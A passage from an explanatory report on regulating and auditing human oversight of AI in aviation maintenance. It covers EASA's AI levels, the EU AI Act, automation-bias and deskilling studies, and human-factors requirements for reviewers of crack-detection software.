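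The classification can still help an auditor, because the applicant has to document how the system will be used. EASA asks for a concept of operations that describes who will use the system, what expertise they need, how tasks are divided, and how users and the system will interact. It should also cover situations in which the system performs badly. An auditor can compare this document with what happens in practice, for example on a night shift.

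If the installed screen offers only a "confirm" button, the system does not match its classification, and somebody has to correct one or the other. A subtler problem arises if the screen works but accepting takes one click while rejecting requires a written justification and a manager's approval. The engineer still has full authority in EASA's sense, which concerns whether the engineer needs the machine's approval, not a manager's. But if no manager is available at four in the morning and the engine has to leave at six, a rejection may not take effect in time. The system's level can therefore be correct even when the engineer has little control over the outcome.

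### What binds an aviation organisation today

EASA offers the concept paper as early guidance for applicants until formal rules exist. It is not law, but it can have legal force in a particular case. According to its AI roadmap, EASA was already applying the first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one project. An engine shop that buys inspection software is not normally subject to such conditions.

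EASA published its first draft of general rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes specifications for trustworthy AI and covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a planned three-month consultation, with a second proposal to follow in 2026. Comments did not close until March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses when Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) appeared that September.

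The second proposal matters more to a workshop because it is meant to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's plan for the whole project, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, from pilot licensing to ground handling. One is the continuing airworthiness regulation, which contains Part-145. Until that amendment takes effect, Part-145 has no duties specific to AI, but the workshop must still manage the software as it would any other change that creates a hazard.

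EASA released another concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the paper extends the guidance to Level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent. It also covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog post about the paper's opening chapters, describes two forms of supervision for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate technical system imitates a watchful human. EASA designed both, on this account, to satisfy the human oversight duty in the EU's AI Act.

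Delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with the wording of that duty. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
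- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system

A second machine is not a natural person, however well it performs. Human designers and managers would still oversee the operation in a looser sense, but they would not watch it in real time.

Even for ordinary high-risk systems, the duty leaves room for judgement. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, discusses two kinds of measure that are required "where appropriate": built-in constraints that a system cannot override, and mechanisms that help a person decide whether and when to intervene. The commentary infers that legislators did not mean to impose them on every high-risk system.

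### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Aviation has still more flexibility, because Article 14 does not apply to it directly. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections, and the basic aviation regulation is in Section B. Only a few of the Act's provisions, including Article 108 but not Article 14, apply to high-risk systems in products covered by Section B.

Article 108 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it adopts implementing acts (detailed rules under the aviation regulation) on AI systems that are safety components, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That section includes Article 14, on human oversight. The oversight duty therefore reaches an airline or workshop only after EASA has proposed a rule, the Commission has adopted it and the rule has taken effect. Having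 to take the duty "into account" also leaves the Commission more discretion than having to copy it word for word.

Article 108 refers to Section 2, which mostly concerns the system and its documentation. It therefore leaves out the duty in Section 3 that requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That duty would bear most directly on who staffs an engine shop during a night shift. EASA could still include a similar duty in its own rules for organisations.

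The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the general dates for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before many of the original duties would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
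| Systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 does not become binding on aircraft systems on the second date, in August 2028, because those systems still depend on aviation rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to the same sectoral arrangement because the two laws might overlap if applied together, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Omnibus also amended the basic aviation regulation.

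Like Bentley's trade article, iFactory's *EASA AI Trustworthiness Framework for Aviation*, a software vendor's guide, presents EASA's draft framework as settled law. It calls the framework the regulatory baseline for every machine-learning application that affects airworthiness. It also places AI that suggests actions at Level 1A, whereas EASA places it at 1B. A workshop that relied on this guide could misclassify its software and cite a legal duty that does not yet exist.

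However, aviation companies are not exempt from the rest of the Act. Annex III includes AI that monitors and evaluates employees. If the engine shop bought an AI system to score how carefully each engineer reviews images, that system could be high-risk from December 2027, even though the crack-detection software was not. This would apply wherever the supplier was based, because the Article 2 text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market.

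### The United States

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance has no equivalent of EASA's six AI Levels. It starts with particular uses of AI and the evidence each needs, and leaves broader standards for later. Its main distinction is between AI that has finished learning before it enters service and AI that continues to learn in operation. The FAA also advises against personifying AI, advice that fits poorly with EASA's language of teams and shared authority.

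US operating rules already make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, whether or not the equipment contains AI. But a pilot can hold that authority and still not notice what the automation is doing, as happened with the crew of Asiana flight 214.

The European approach gives developers and authorities a common vocabulary, and a developer can learn early which questions to expect. The FAA can fit the evidence it requires to each case without first deciding whether a tool is 1B or 2A, but it may require different evidence for two similar tools. An inspector in a US repair shop has no level to consult. A level would help only so much, because a European inspector who knows it still has to find out what the engineer is able to do and actually does.

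### Should AI have any authority at all?

Two pilots' associations want a firmer limit: ECA, the European Cockpit Association, and its worldwide counterpart IFALPA, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, they argue that an AI system should present a pilot with options, never with a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and its confidence in each. The pilot should choose an option, or none, and start any action. They say pilots must also be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

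This would permit most Level 1 systems and rule out 2B and above. It would also exclude much of 2A, since an AI system that decides to continue an automatic landing does more than offer options. Even some 1B designs might fail, because a system that suggests a single radio frequency or simply reports no cracks comes close to presenting a fixed outcome.

ECA and IFALPA mainly argue that as long as people are accountable for results, they need a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. If a pilot and an AI system share decisions, it may be unclear who is liable for a bad one. Pilots might then try to protect themselves from blame instead of looking for the best decision.

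EASA keeps the end user accountable throughout Levels 1 and 2 and leaves the effect on accountability at Level 3 for later guidance. This works reasonably well at 2A, where the user can cross-check every decision. It is less convincing at 2B, where the pilots have identified a real mismatch between authority and accountability. By EASA's own definition, the user has only partial authority at that level, and the system makes some decisions in relative independence, yet the user is just as accountable as at 2A.

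In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about the draft rules, ECA goes further by warning against any framework that people could read as granting AI "operational authority, even limited" in safety-critical work. It bases this warning on the technology's current maturity, so the objection may not be permanent. Pilots also have an interest in the outcome, because a virtual co-pilot could replace one of them. Their interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

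EASA argues in the same article that classifying systems by authority lets low-risk uses advance faster and reserves the strongest safeguards for the most critical ones. It also initially restricts how critical an AI system's function may be, and it does not allow safety-related systems to continue learning in service. A developer may update the model only through a controlled and documented change.

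Another argument for grading is that conventional autopilots already act without asking permission for each movement, while pilots supervise them. A ban on all automatic action by AI would treat two systems differently even if they did the same job equally well. The associations can reply that engineers can trace a conventional autopilot's behaviour through its design, while some AI models are "black boxes" that nobody can trace in the same way. They consider such models unsuitable for aircraft and maintenance. But their demand that AI have no more authority than any normal aircraft system does not by itself rule out automatic action, because some normal systems act automatically. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what evidence would show that an AI system is predictable enough to supervise.

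Level 2B is harder for EASA to justify. A pilot who answers for decisions the system made relatively independently needs more than a general right to intervene, because the pilot has to notice a bad decision in time to reverse it. The pilots' rule would avoid this problem by keeping every choice with a person. But it would not have helped in the engine shop, where the software only advised and the engineer made the final choice without anyone looking at the blades.

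## Why human reviewers miss machine errors

Even engineers who look at the blades themselves can miss the software's mistakes, and sometimes they miss a fault they would have found without the software. One cause is automation bias, which EASA warned about in its inspection example. Psychologists who studied cockpits in the 1990s divided the resulting errors into two kinds. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it.

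In the engine shop, an engineer makes a commission error by replacing a sound blade because the software marked a streak of soot, and an omission error by passing a cracked blade because the software left it unmarked. The omission error is more dangerous here because the cracked blade goes back into service.

### The flight-simulation experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed buttons in response to 100 events. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

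The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed 41 percent of these events on average, compared with 3 percent for students without it. The events were therefore easy to see, and having the aid made students much more likely to miss them. At six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 65 percent of the time.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was right 88 times. Removing the aid would have prevented the automation bias but increased total errors. Crack-detection software could have the same mixed effect, so finding more cracks wouldn't show that engineers were still checking for the ones the software misses.

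Trained pilots have made errors similar to those of students in laboratory studies, who have little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs of fire.

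Some of the pilots' compliance may have come from urgency, because hesitating over a real fire endangers the aircraft. An engineer inspecting blades has more time to check. But the pilots' actions still differed from what they said was right. This matters for any audit that relies on interviews, because licensed staff can know the correct procedure and explain it well without following it.

### Following wrong advice

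Much of the newer evidence concerns clinicians, some of whose work closely resembles blade inspection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

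| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The participants were professionals doing a familiar kind of task, so the findings are more relevant to the engine shop than those of the student experiments. But they were reading test images with simulated advice, and no patient was waiting for the result. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a licensed engineer would miss a crack. They do show that an engineer's licence and years of service are poor evidence of a thorough review.

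*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice for three cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

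Physicians who received only sound AI advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and chose the right diagnosis in 90.5 percent of cases. Those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3 percent and chose the right diagnosis in 76.1 percent of cases. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice instead of harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline.

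People may defer to confident advice whatever its source. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that the label made no difference to the clinicians' accuracy. Telling engineers that a result "is only the computer's opinion" may therefore do little to protect them.

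### Missing what the machine did not flag

Omission errors have received less attention in recent experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public, but could measure only commission errors because participants always received an explicit recommendation. The mammogram experiment and the trial in Pakistan also gave people a suggestion to accept or reject.

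An engineer using crack-detection software has two jobs that correspond to these errors. The engineer has to judge the marks the software makes and search the blades it leaves unmarked. An engineer might do the first job very well, regularly rejecting marks that turn out to be soot, without ever opening an image of an unmarked blade. The shop's records would show that the engineer often disagrees with the software, but it would take a separate test to show whether the engineer could find a crack the software had missed.

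Rare errors are harder to catch because people's attention tends to decline when they watch for something that seldom appears. In Skitka's experiment, students without the aid had to find all 100 events themselves, while those with it had to find only the six it missed. The aid may have made students less vigilant partly because close monitoring seemed unnecessary.

The engine shop's problem is more extreme. At one error in 200 engines and 300 engines a year, six engineers who share the work equally will each encounter an error about once every four years. Until then, they will find nothing however carefully they search the unmarked blades, and they will learn that they can skip the search without consequences.

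Experiments seldom reproduce such rare errors because researchers need enough errors to measure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a medical decision experiment, used a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time, so that there would be enough wrong advice to study over-reliance but not so much that participants would distrust the system. In the Pakistani trial, half the cases in one group contained errors. Reviewers who meet errors that often have more reason to stay alert than an engineer who meets one every four years. The shop's real detection rate could therefore be lower than laboratory results suggest, although engineers' training and responsibility could raise it.

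### Time and effort

The evidence that time pressure causes reviewers to miss errors is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines automation bias in pathology, concludes from earlier research that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task or context. If the engine shop doubled its ten-minute allowance, an engineer might still look at only the marked images and finish early, so the shop would have to check how engineers used the extra time.

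The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when corrections took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The task was far simpler than an engine inspection, and the participants did not risk losing a professional licence. Still, a shop whose software makes it harder to reject a result than to accept it should expect some engineers to let doubtful results pass.

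Skilled people also substitute quicker checks for a full review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who supervise AI agents that write code. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and interviews cannot measure how many errors the developers missed. But the engineer who read only the first page of the software's report took a similar shortcut.

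### When trusting the machine is reasonable

Following a machine's advice is often the right choice. Researchers call reliance calibrated when a person's trust matches the machine's reliability in the situation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes from this research that a test must measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors. Otherwise, an engineer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

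Distrust can be a bigger problem than overreliance. Participants at the Military Academy and among the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A trial published in 2024, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, found something similar among 50 physicians who diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so access to the model helped the physicians little even though it was better at the task.

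Automation bias may also be weaker among experts doing their usual work than among non-experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The mammogram experiment, in which radiologists rated mammograms, is an important exception.

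A real clinical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also found no sign of copying. Researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help and could not reliably tell the two sets apart, which suggests that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison did not test how physicians would have responded to a seriously wrong assessment.

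A person and a machine together can outperform either alone if they make different mistakes and the person can tell whose judgement to trust. There is stronger evidence that the pair outperforms an unaided person than that it outperforms the machine alone. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors used a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1 percent of patients examined with AI assistance and in 46.6 percent of those examined without it. The trial did not test the software alone. In Skitka's experiment, people with the aid were right about 89 percent of the time, barely more often than the aid itself.

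The engineer can reasonably trust the software only up to an unusual limit, because the shop may depend on the engineer's review to catch the software's rare errors. Before deciding whether the engineer trusts the software too much, an auditor therefore has to ask which errors the shop relies on the engineer to catch.

### Loss of skill

An engineer who examines every image carefully can also miss a crack because their skill has faded from lack of practice. The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 Polish colonoscopy study, also covered in *Augmentation or erosion?*, which compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations before and 22.4 percent after. This suggests that regular use of AI had weakened the doctors' own searching, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule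 out that other changes in the patients or clinics caused the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 13 Norwegian doctors who each performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

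| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The estimate is precise enough that a fall as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely among these doctors as a whole, although the two studies measured slightly different things. The evidence is weaker for individual beginners, because three of the seven did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

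Learning with AI might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors, so differences between individuals could explain much of the result.

An engineer who mostly confirms reports might lose more skill than these doctors, because a colonoscopist still steers the camera while searching, which keeps part of the skill in use even when software marks the polyps. Ray (2026), in *AI Considerations*, a presentation from New Zealand's aviation regulator, recommends "critical thinking" exercises in recurrent training to counter skill loss. Having engineers inspect some engines without the software each year and comparing their results over time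 would check for skill loss more directly. Because the evidence is divided, an auditor has no basis for assuming that engineers have either lost the skill or kept it.

### Which remedies help

**Experience** reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The very experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and people saw only its label, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and online participants 75.5 percent. When people saw only the AI's written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. It is sensible to have the most senior engineer review the software's output, but that engineer's reviews still need to be checked.

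**The effect of a warning** depends on the information it gives the reviewer. Skitka's second experiment involved 144 students and the same kind of simulator. For half the crews, the aid added the word "Verify" to every instruction, which made no difference to the number of errors of either kind. A message that appears with every instruction doesn't help the reviewer identify the wrong one.

A more specific warning worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each case. Their diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's. The trial tested the general and case-specific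 information together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Three other language models produced the traffic light, so it was partly a second machine check. Ray similarly recommends an independent model check alongside the human sign-off. In the engine shop, a second crack-detection model could alert the engineer whenever the two models disagreed. This would help most when errors are rare, because the engineer is then least attentive. But if both models were trained on similar images, they might miss the same crack, and their agreement could make the engineer even less likely to look for it.

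**Training** had a limited effect in the same student experiment. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce commission errors. Teaching them about automation bias and how to avoid it significantly reduced these errors, from an average of 3.84 out of six with the usual instructions to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. The physicians in Pakistan made errors despite 20 hours of AI training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped. A certificate from a course on automation bias is therefore weak evidence that an engineer will search unmarked blades.

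Studies of whether explanations help reviewers catch AI errors have had conflicting results. In one study cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians using systematically biased AI were 61.7 percent accurate without explanations and 63.9 percent accurate with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. By contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians identify and correct errors.

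*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, which may explain the difference. A box around a suspected crack is easy to check because the engineer can look inside it. When the software reports no cracks, it has nothing to mark, and the engineer can check the result only by searching the whole image. Explanations are therefore least useful where a missed crack is the main danger.

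**A second reviewer** did not detectably reduce omission or commission errors in Skitka's second experiment, which compared 48 students working alone with 96 working in pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring and saw the same aid, but the second student also had to solve multiplication problems, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a second reviewer who has no other task and has not seen the machine's answer. But a second signature on a blade inspection may add little if the second engineer starts from the software's report and the first engineer's agreement with it. Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's is one way to keep the two assessments separate.

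**Accountability** is the remedy that sign-offs depend on most, because a signature makes a named person answerable for the result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias* with pilots on simulated flights in automated cockpits. Making pilots accountable as part of the experiment did not significantly affect their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other evidence and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern after the experiment, so it doesn't prove that feeling accountable caused the checking, and more careful pilots may also feel more responsible.

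The same pilots often remembered seeing evidence that had not been there. They expected certain signs to accompany an event and later described those signs as part of their reasoning. Likewise, an engineer who approved a cracked blade a month ago could honestly describe, in detail, examining an image that nobody had opened.

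## What human-machine teaming requirements demand of design, training and staffing

Some of a reviewer's errors result from decisions made months earlier. A maintenance shop may have bought software that hides the original images, allowed too little time for the inspection, or left nobody on the night shift with authority to hold an engine. The engineer doing the inspection can't correct any of this during the shift. In aviation, two sets of requirements cover these earlier decisions. The first is the chapter on human factors (how people work with equipment and procedures) in EASA's March 2024 concept paper, which is mainly for developers. The second, from EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation for European air traffic management, contains more requirements for organisations that use AI.

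### Cooperation and collaboration

The two kinds of teamwork at AI Level 2 require different communication. In cooperation (2A), as EASA defines it, the system helps the end user achieve the user's own goal and gives feedback on its decisions and actions. Communication beyond that feedback is not essential, and the two need not share situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Collaboration (2B), in which the user and system share a goal and the division of tasks can change, requires both communication and shared situation awareness.

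*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes a prototype for airport control towers in which the controller and the AI can cooperate with very little communication. The Intelligent Sequence Assistant works out the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. If an arriving aircraft is faster than expected, the assistant displays a new order, and the controller can ask for the reason. If the controller does nothing for a short time, the change takes effect. The controller therefore has control only if they notice the new order in time, and a controller who was too busy to see it will appear to have agreed.

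Collaboration requires much more of the design. Under objectives HF-01 to HF-03, the system should build its own representation of the situation, strengthen the user's awareness and support shared awareness. It should also be able to revise its representation when the user asks, for instance when a pilot knows that a sensor is wrong. HF-08 requires it to propose alternatives and give reasons for them. HF-09 covers changes to the division of tasks, such as a pilot handing over the radio for the rest of a flight.

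The crack-detection software is at Level 1B, so few of these objectives apply to it. EASA offers design principles for explanations from Level 1B upwards but reserves its new teaming objectives for Level 2. For Level 1 it otherwise relies on existing rules, in particular CS 25.1302, which requires flight decks to help crews avoid and manage errors. That rule does not cover a workshop's inspection screen. Air traffic control has a similar gap, because the EU regulation deals with controllers' fatigue, stress and rosters but does not require human factors work in designing new equipment.

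### Explanations a reviewer can use

Under Objective EXP-10, the developer should decide what explanation the user needs for each output that matters to the task. The next seven objectives describe what makes an explanation good.

| The explanation should be | Objectives | What this could mean in the engine shop |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | EXP-11 | A box marks each suspected crack, and its colour always has the same meaning. |
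| Relevant | EXP-12 | The engineer can use it to judge whether the software's result is right. |
| Suitably detailed | EXP-13, EXP-14 | A new engineer sees more than an expert, and either can change the setting if the software allows it. |
| Timely | EXP-15, EXP-16 | It is available before the engineer decides, with more detail on request. |
| Valid | EXP-17 | The area inside the box is what actually led the software to report a crack. |

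EASA says a relevant explanation might include the system's goal, the context of its training, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. The training context could be particularly useful to the engineer, who would have reason to check sooty blades more carefully if the software had learned mostly from clean ones.

When a system should explain an action depends on the action's consequences. A system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear should tell the crew before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation may have to come afterwards, so users have to interpret the system's behaviour from what they learned in training. EASA calls this "latent explainability". It makes training part of the design, because users will have no other explanation when they most urgently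 need to deal with a wrong output.

According to EASA's guidance on detail, users who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while those who don't may ask for more. This probably describes what users want, but it is a poor guide to what they need. An engineer who trusts the software too much would get the fewest reasons to look again, despite benefiting most from them.

Validity is the hardest attribute to prove, and EASA suggests no method for it. An explanation can be clear and convincing without reflecting how the software reached its result. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) proposes that people assess AI agents that control traffic in a simulated copy of UK airspace. The agents show their plans in a format familiar to controllers, and people judge those plans as part of assessing how well the agents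 plan. Assessors can also compare a plan with what the agent does next, but they can't check a box around a suspected crack in this way.

Even when the software reports no cracks, it can warn about the conditions under which it worked. EXP-19 requires information about unsafe operating conditions in time for the user to act, and EXP-18 requires training in how to respond. If the software warned that six photographs were too dark, the engineer could retake them. But it can only warn about conditions its developer thought to monitor.

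### Errors, workload and failures

EASA expects AI to change the mistakes people make. Users may follow wrong outputs more often as systems move from Level 1B to 2B. They may also leave a task undone because they think the system is doing it. For example, an engineer might assume that the software rejects blurred photographs when the developer left that check to the engineer. Since users will have more outputs to acknowledge and approve, a slip such as pressing the wrong button will matter more.

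Under HF-26, developers should minimise errors that the design itself encourages, partly by testing with a wide range of users. HF-28 to HF-30 require systems that tolerate users' errors, give users a chance to notice their mistakes and alert them when something is wrong. HF-27 covers errors in teamwork. Under its guidance, if an AI system replaces one of two people, the organisation must review its procedures so that cross-checking stays at least as effective as it was between the two. For example, an engine shop that replaced one of the two engineers inspecting every blade with software would need evidence that the remaining engineer and the software catch at least as many cracks as the two engineers did.

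EASA lists workload management among the chapter's themes but gives it no section of its own. It comes up mainly in guidance on complex situations, where a heavy workload can make a person fixate on one solution. Under HF-05, the system should propose a better solution and act accordingly if the user rejects it. Under HF-07, the system should also detect poor decisions by the user in time-critical situations, possibly from stress in the user's voice. This could help a pilot who has missed something, but it could also put pressure on a pilot who is right, because the system may judge the decision using the same faulty information that the pilot has just rejected.

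Under HF-31 to HF-34, the system should diagnose the problem when it fails, propose a solution, help carry it out and tell the user that it keeps logs. Objective SRM-02 suggests that users might also be able to switch off the AI function when its errors distract them. This helps only if the shop has enough people to inspect engines without the software. Failure alerts also work only if the system detects that it has failed. When the software misses a crack, it has usually run normally, so nothing triggers an alert.

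Under objective ET-02, the system should bear "no risk" of creating over-reliance, which no developer could prove. In experiments, pilots and doctors have followed wrong advice even when they knew better, so an auditor would learn more by asking how much over-reliance the developer measured and what the developer did about it. Kirwan similarly asks how anyone can certify a safety-critical system if its users are likely to become complacent and the AI can fail.

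The 2025 draft rules, NPA 2025-07, address many of the same themes. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary by the drone website 120magl, draft specification DS.AI.170 covers explanations, shared awareness, changes in task allocation and error management. This would move the concept paper's ideas closer to binding rules. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 provides guidance for Level 3. The 2024 paper had already predicted a "very high change" in people's work at Level 3A.

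### EUROCONTROL's wider set of requirements

Kirwan developed the EUROCONTROL requirements in four steps as part of HAIKU, an EU-funded research project. The first step was to identify the kinds of AI that pilots and controllers are likely to work with, concentrating on machine-learning assistants and leaving out large language models. Kirwan then reviewed seven decades of human factors research, and admits that the review was somewhat subjective because it drew on one person's four decades in the field. The last two steps were to turn the gaps in existing requirements into questions that a design team could answer with evidence, and to try those questions on prototypes.

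This produced 165 requirements, 51 of them shared with EASA's guidance. The paper's counts by category, however, add up to 167.

| Area | Requirements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Whether end users help shape the design and identify hazards |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Who is in charge, who does what and how people oversee the AI |
| Sense-making | 44 | Shared awareness, trustworthy information, explanations and emergencies |
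| Communication | 21 | Dialogue, speech and gestures |
| Teamworking | 11 | How people and the AI work together |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Whether people can detect abnormal behaviour and correct it or take over |
| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and how staff acquire them |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, user acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

One of the prototypes, FOCUS, helps a pilot flying alone who has been startled, for example by a lightning strike. Startle can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. FOCUS detects it from signs such as heart rate and breathing, tracks where the pilot is looking and highlights the instrument that needs attention. The pilot remains in charge and can cancel the help at any time.

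Going through the requirements with a design team typically took a day. For FOCUS, the exercise raised 27 issues for the team to consider or test. The team refined how the display shows whether FOCUS is on and planned to measure workload. It also considered whether FOCUS's prompts might interfere with other alerts and how the pilot could keep an overview of the emergency.

The design teams found the exercise useful, and the FOCUS issues are specific enough to support that view. But Kirwan did not compare the requirements with another method or measure whether the changes reduced pilots' errors. The FOCUS team couldn't answer many of the questions on training and organisational readiness because the design was at too early a stage, though a more mature airport system did prompt discussion of staffing and new skills. Still, the requirements have been tested least in the areas where they go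 furthest beyond EASA's.

### Five conditions for an effective review

An auditor with one day in an engine shop cannot check all 165 requirements. The most important ones for a reviewer reduce to five conditions, which the auditor can check before looking at any individual sign-off.

| Condition | Audit question | Acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the engineer see everything needed to find an error, including on blades the software left unmarked? | On the shop's own screen, the auditor can open all 80 original images, the software's known limits and any warnings about image quality. |
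| Time | Can an engineer examine every image and write up a doubt in the time allowed, including at night? | The shop has timed ordinary engineers doing the full task, and its roster provides those hours. |
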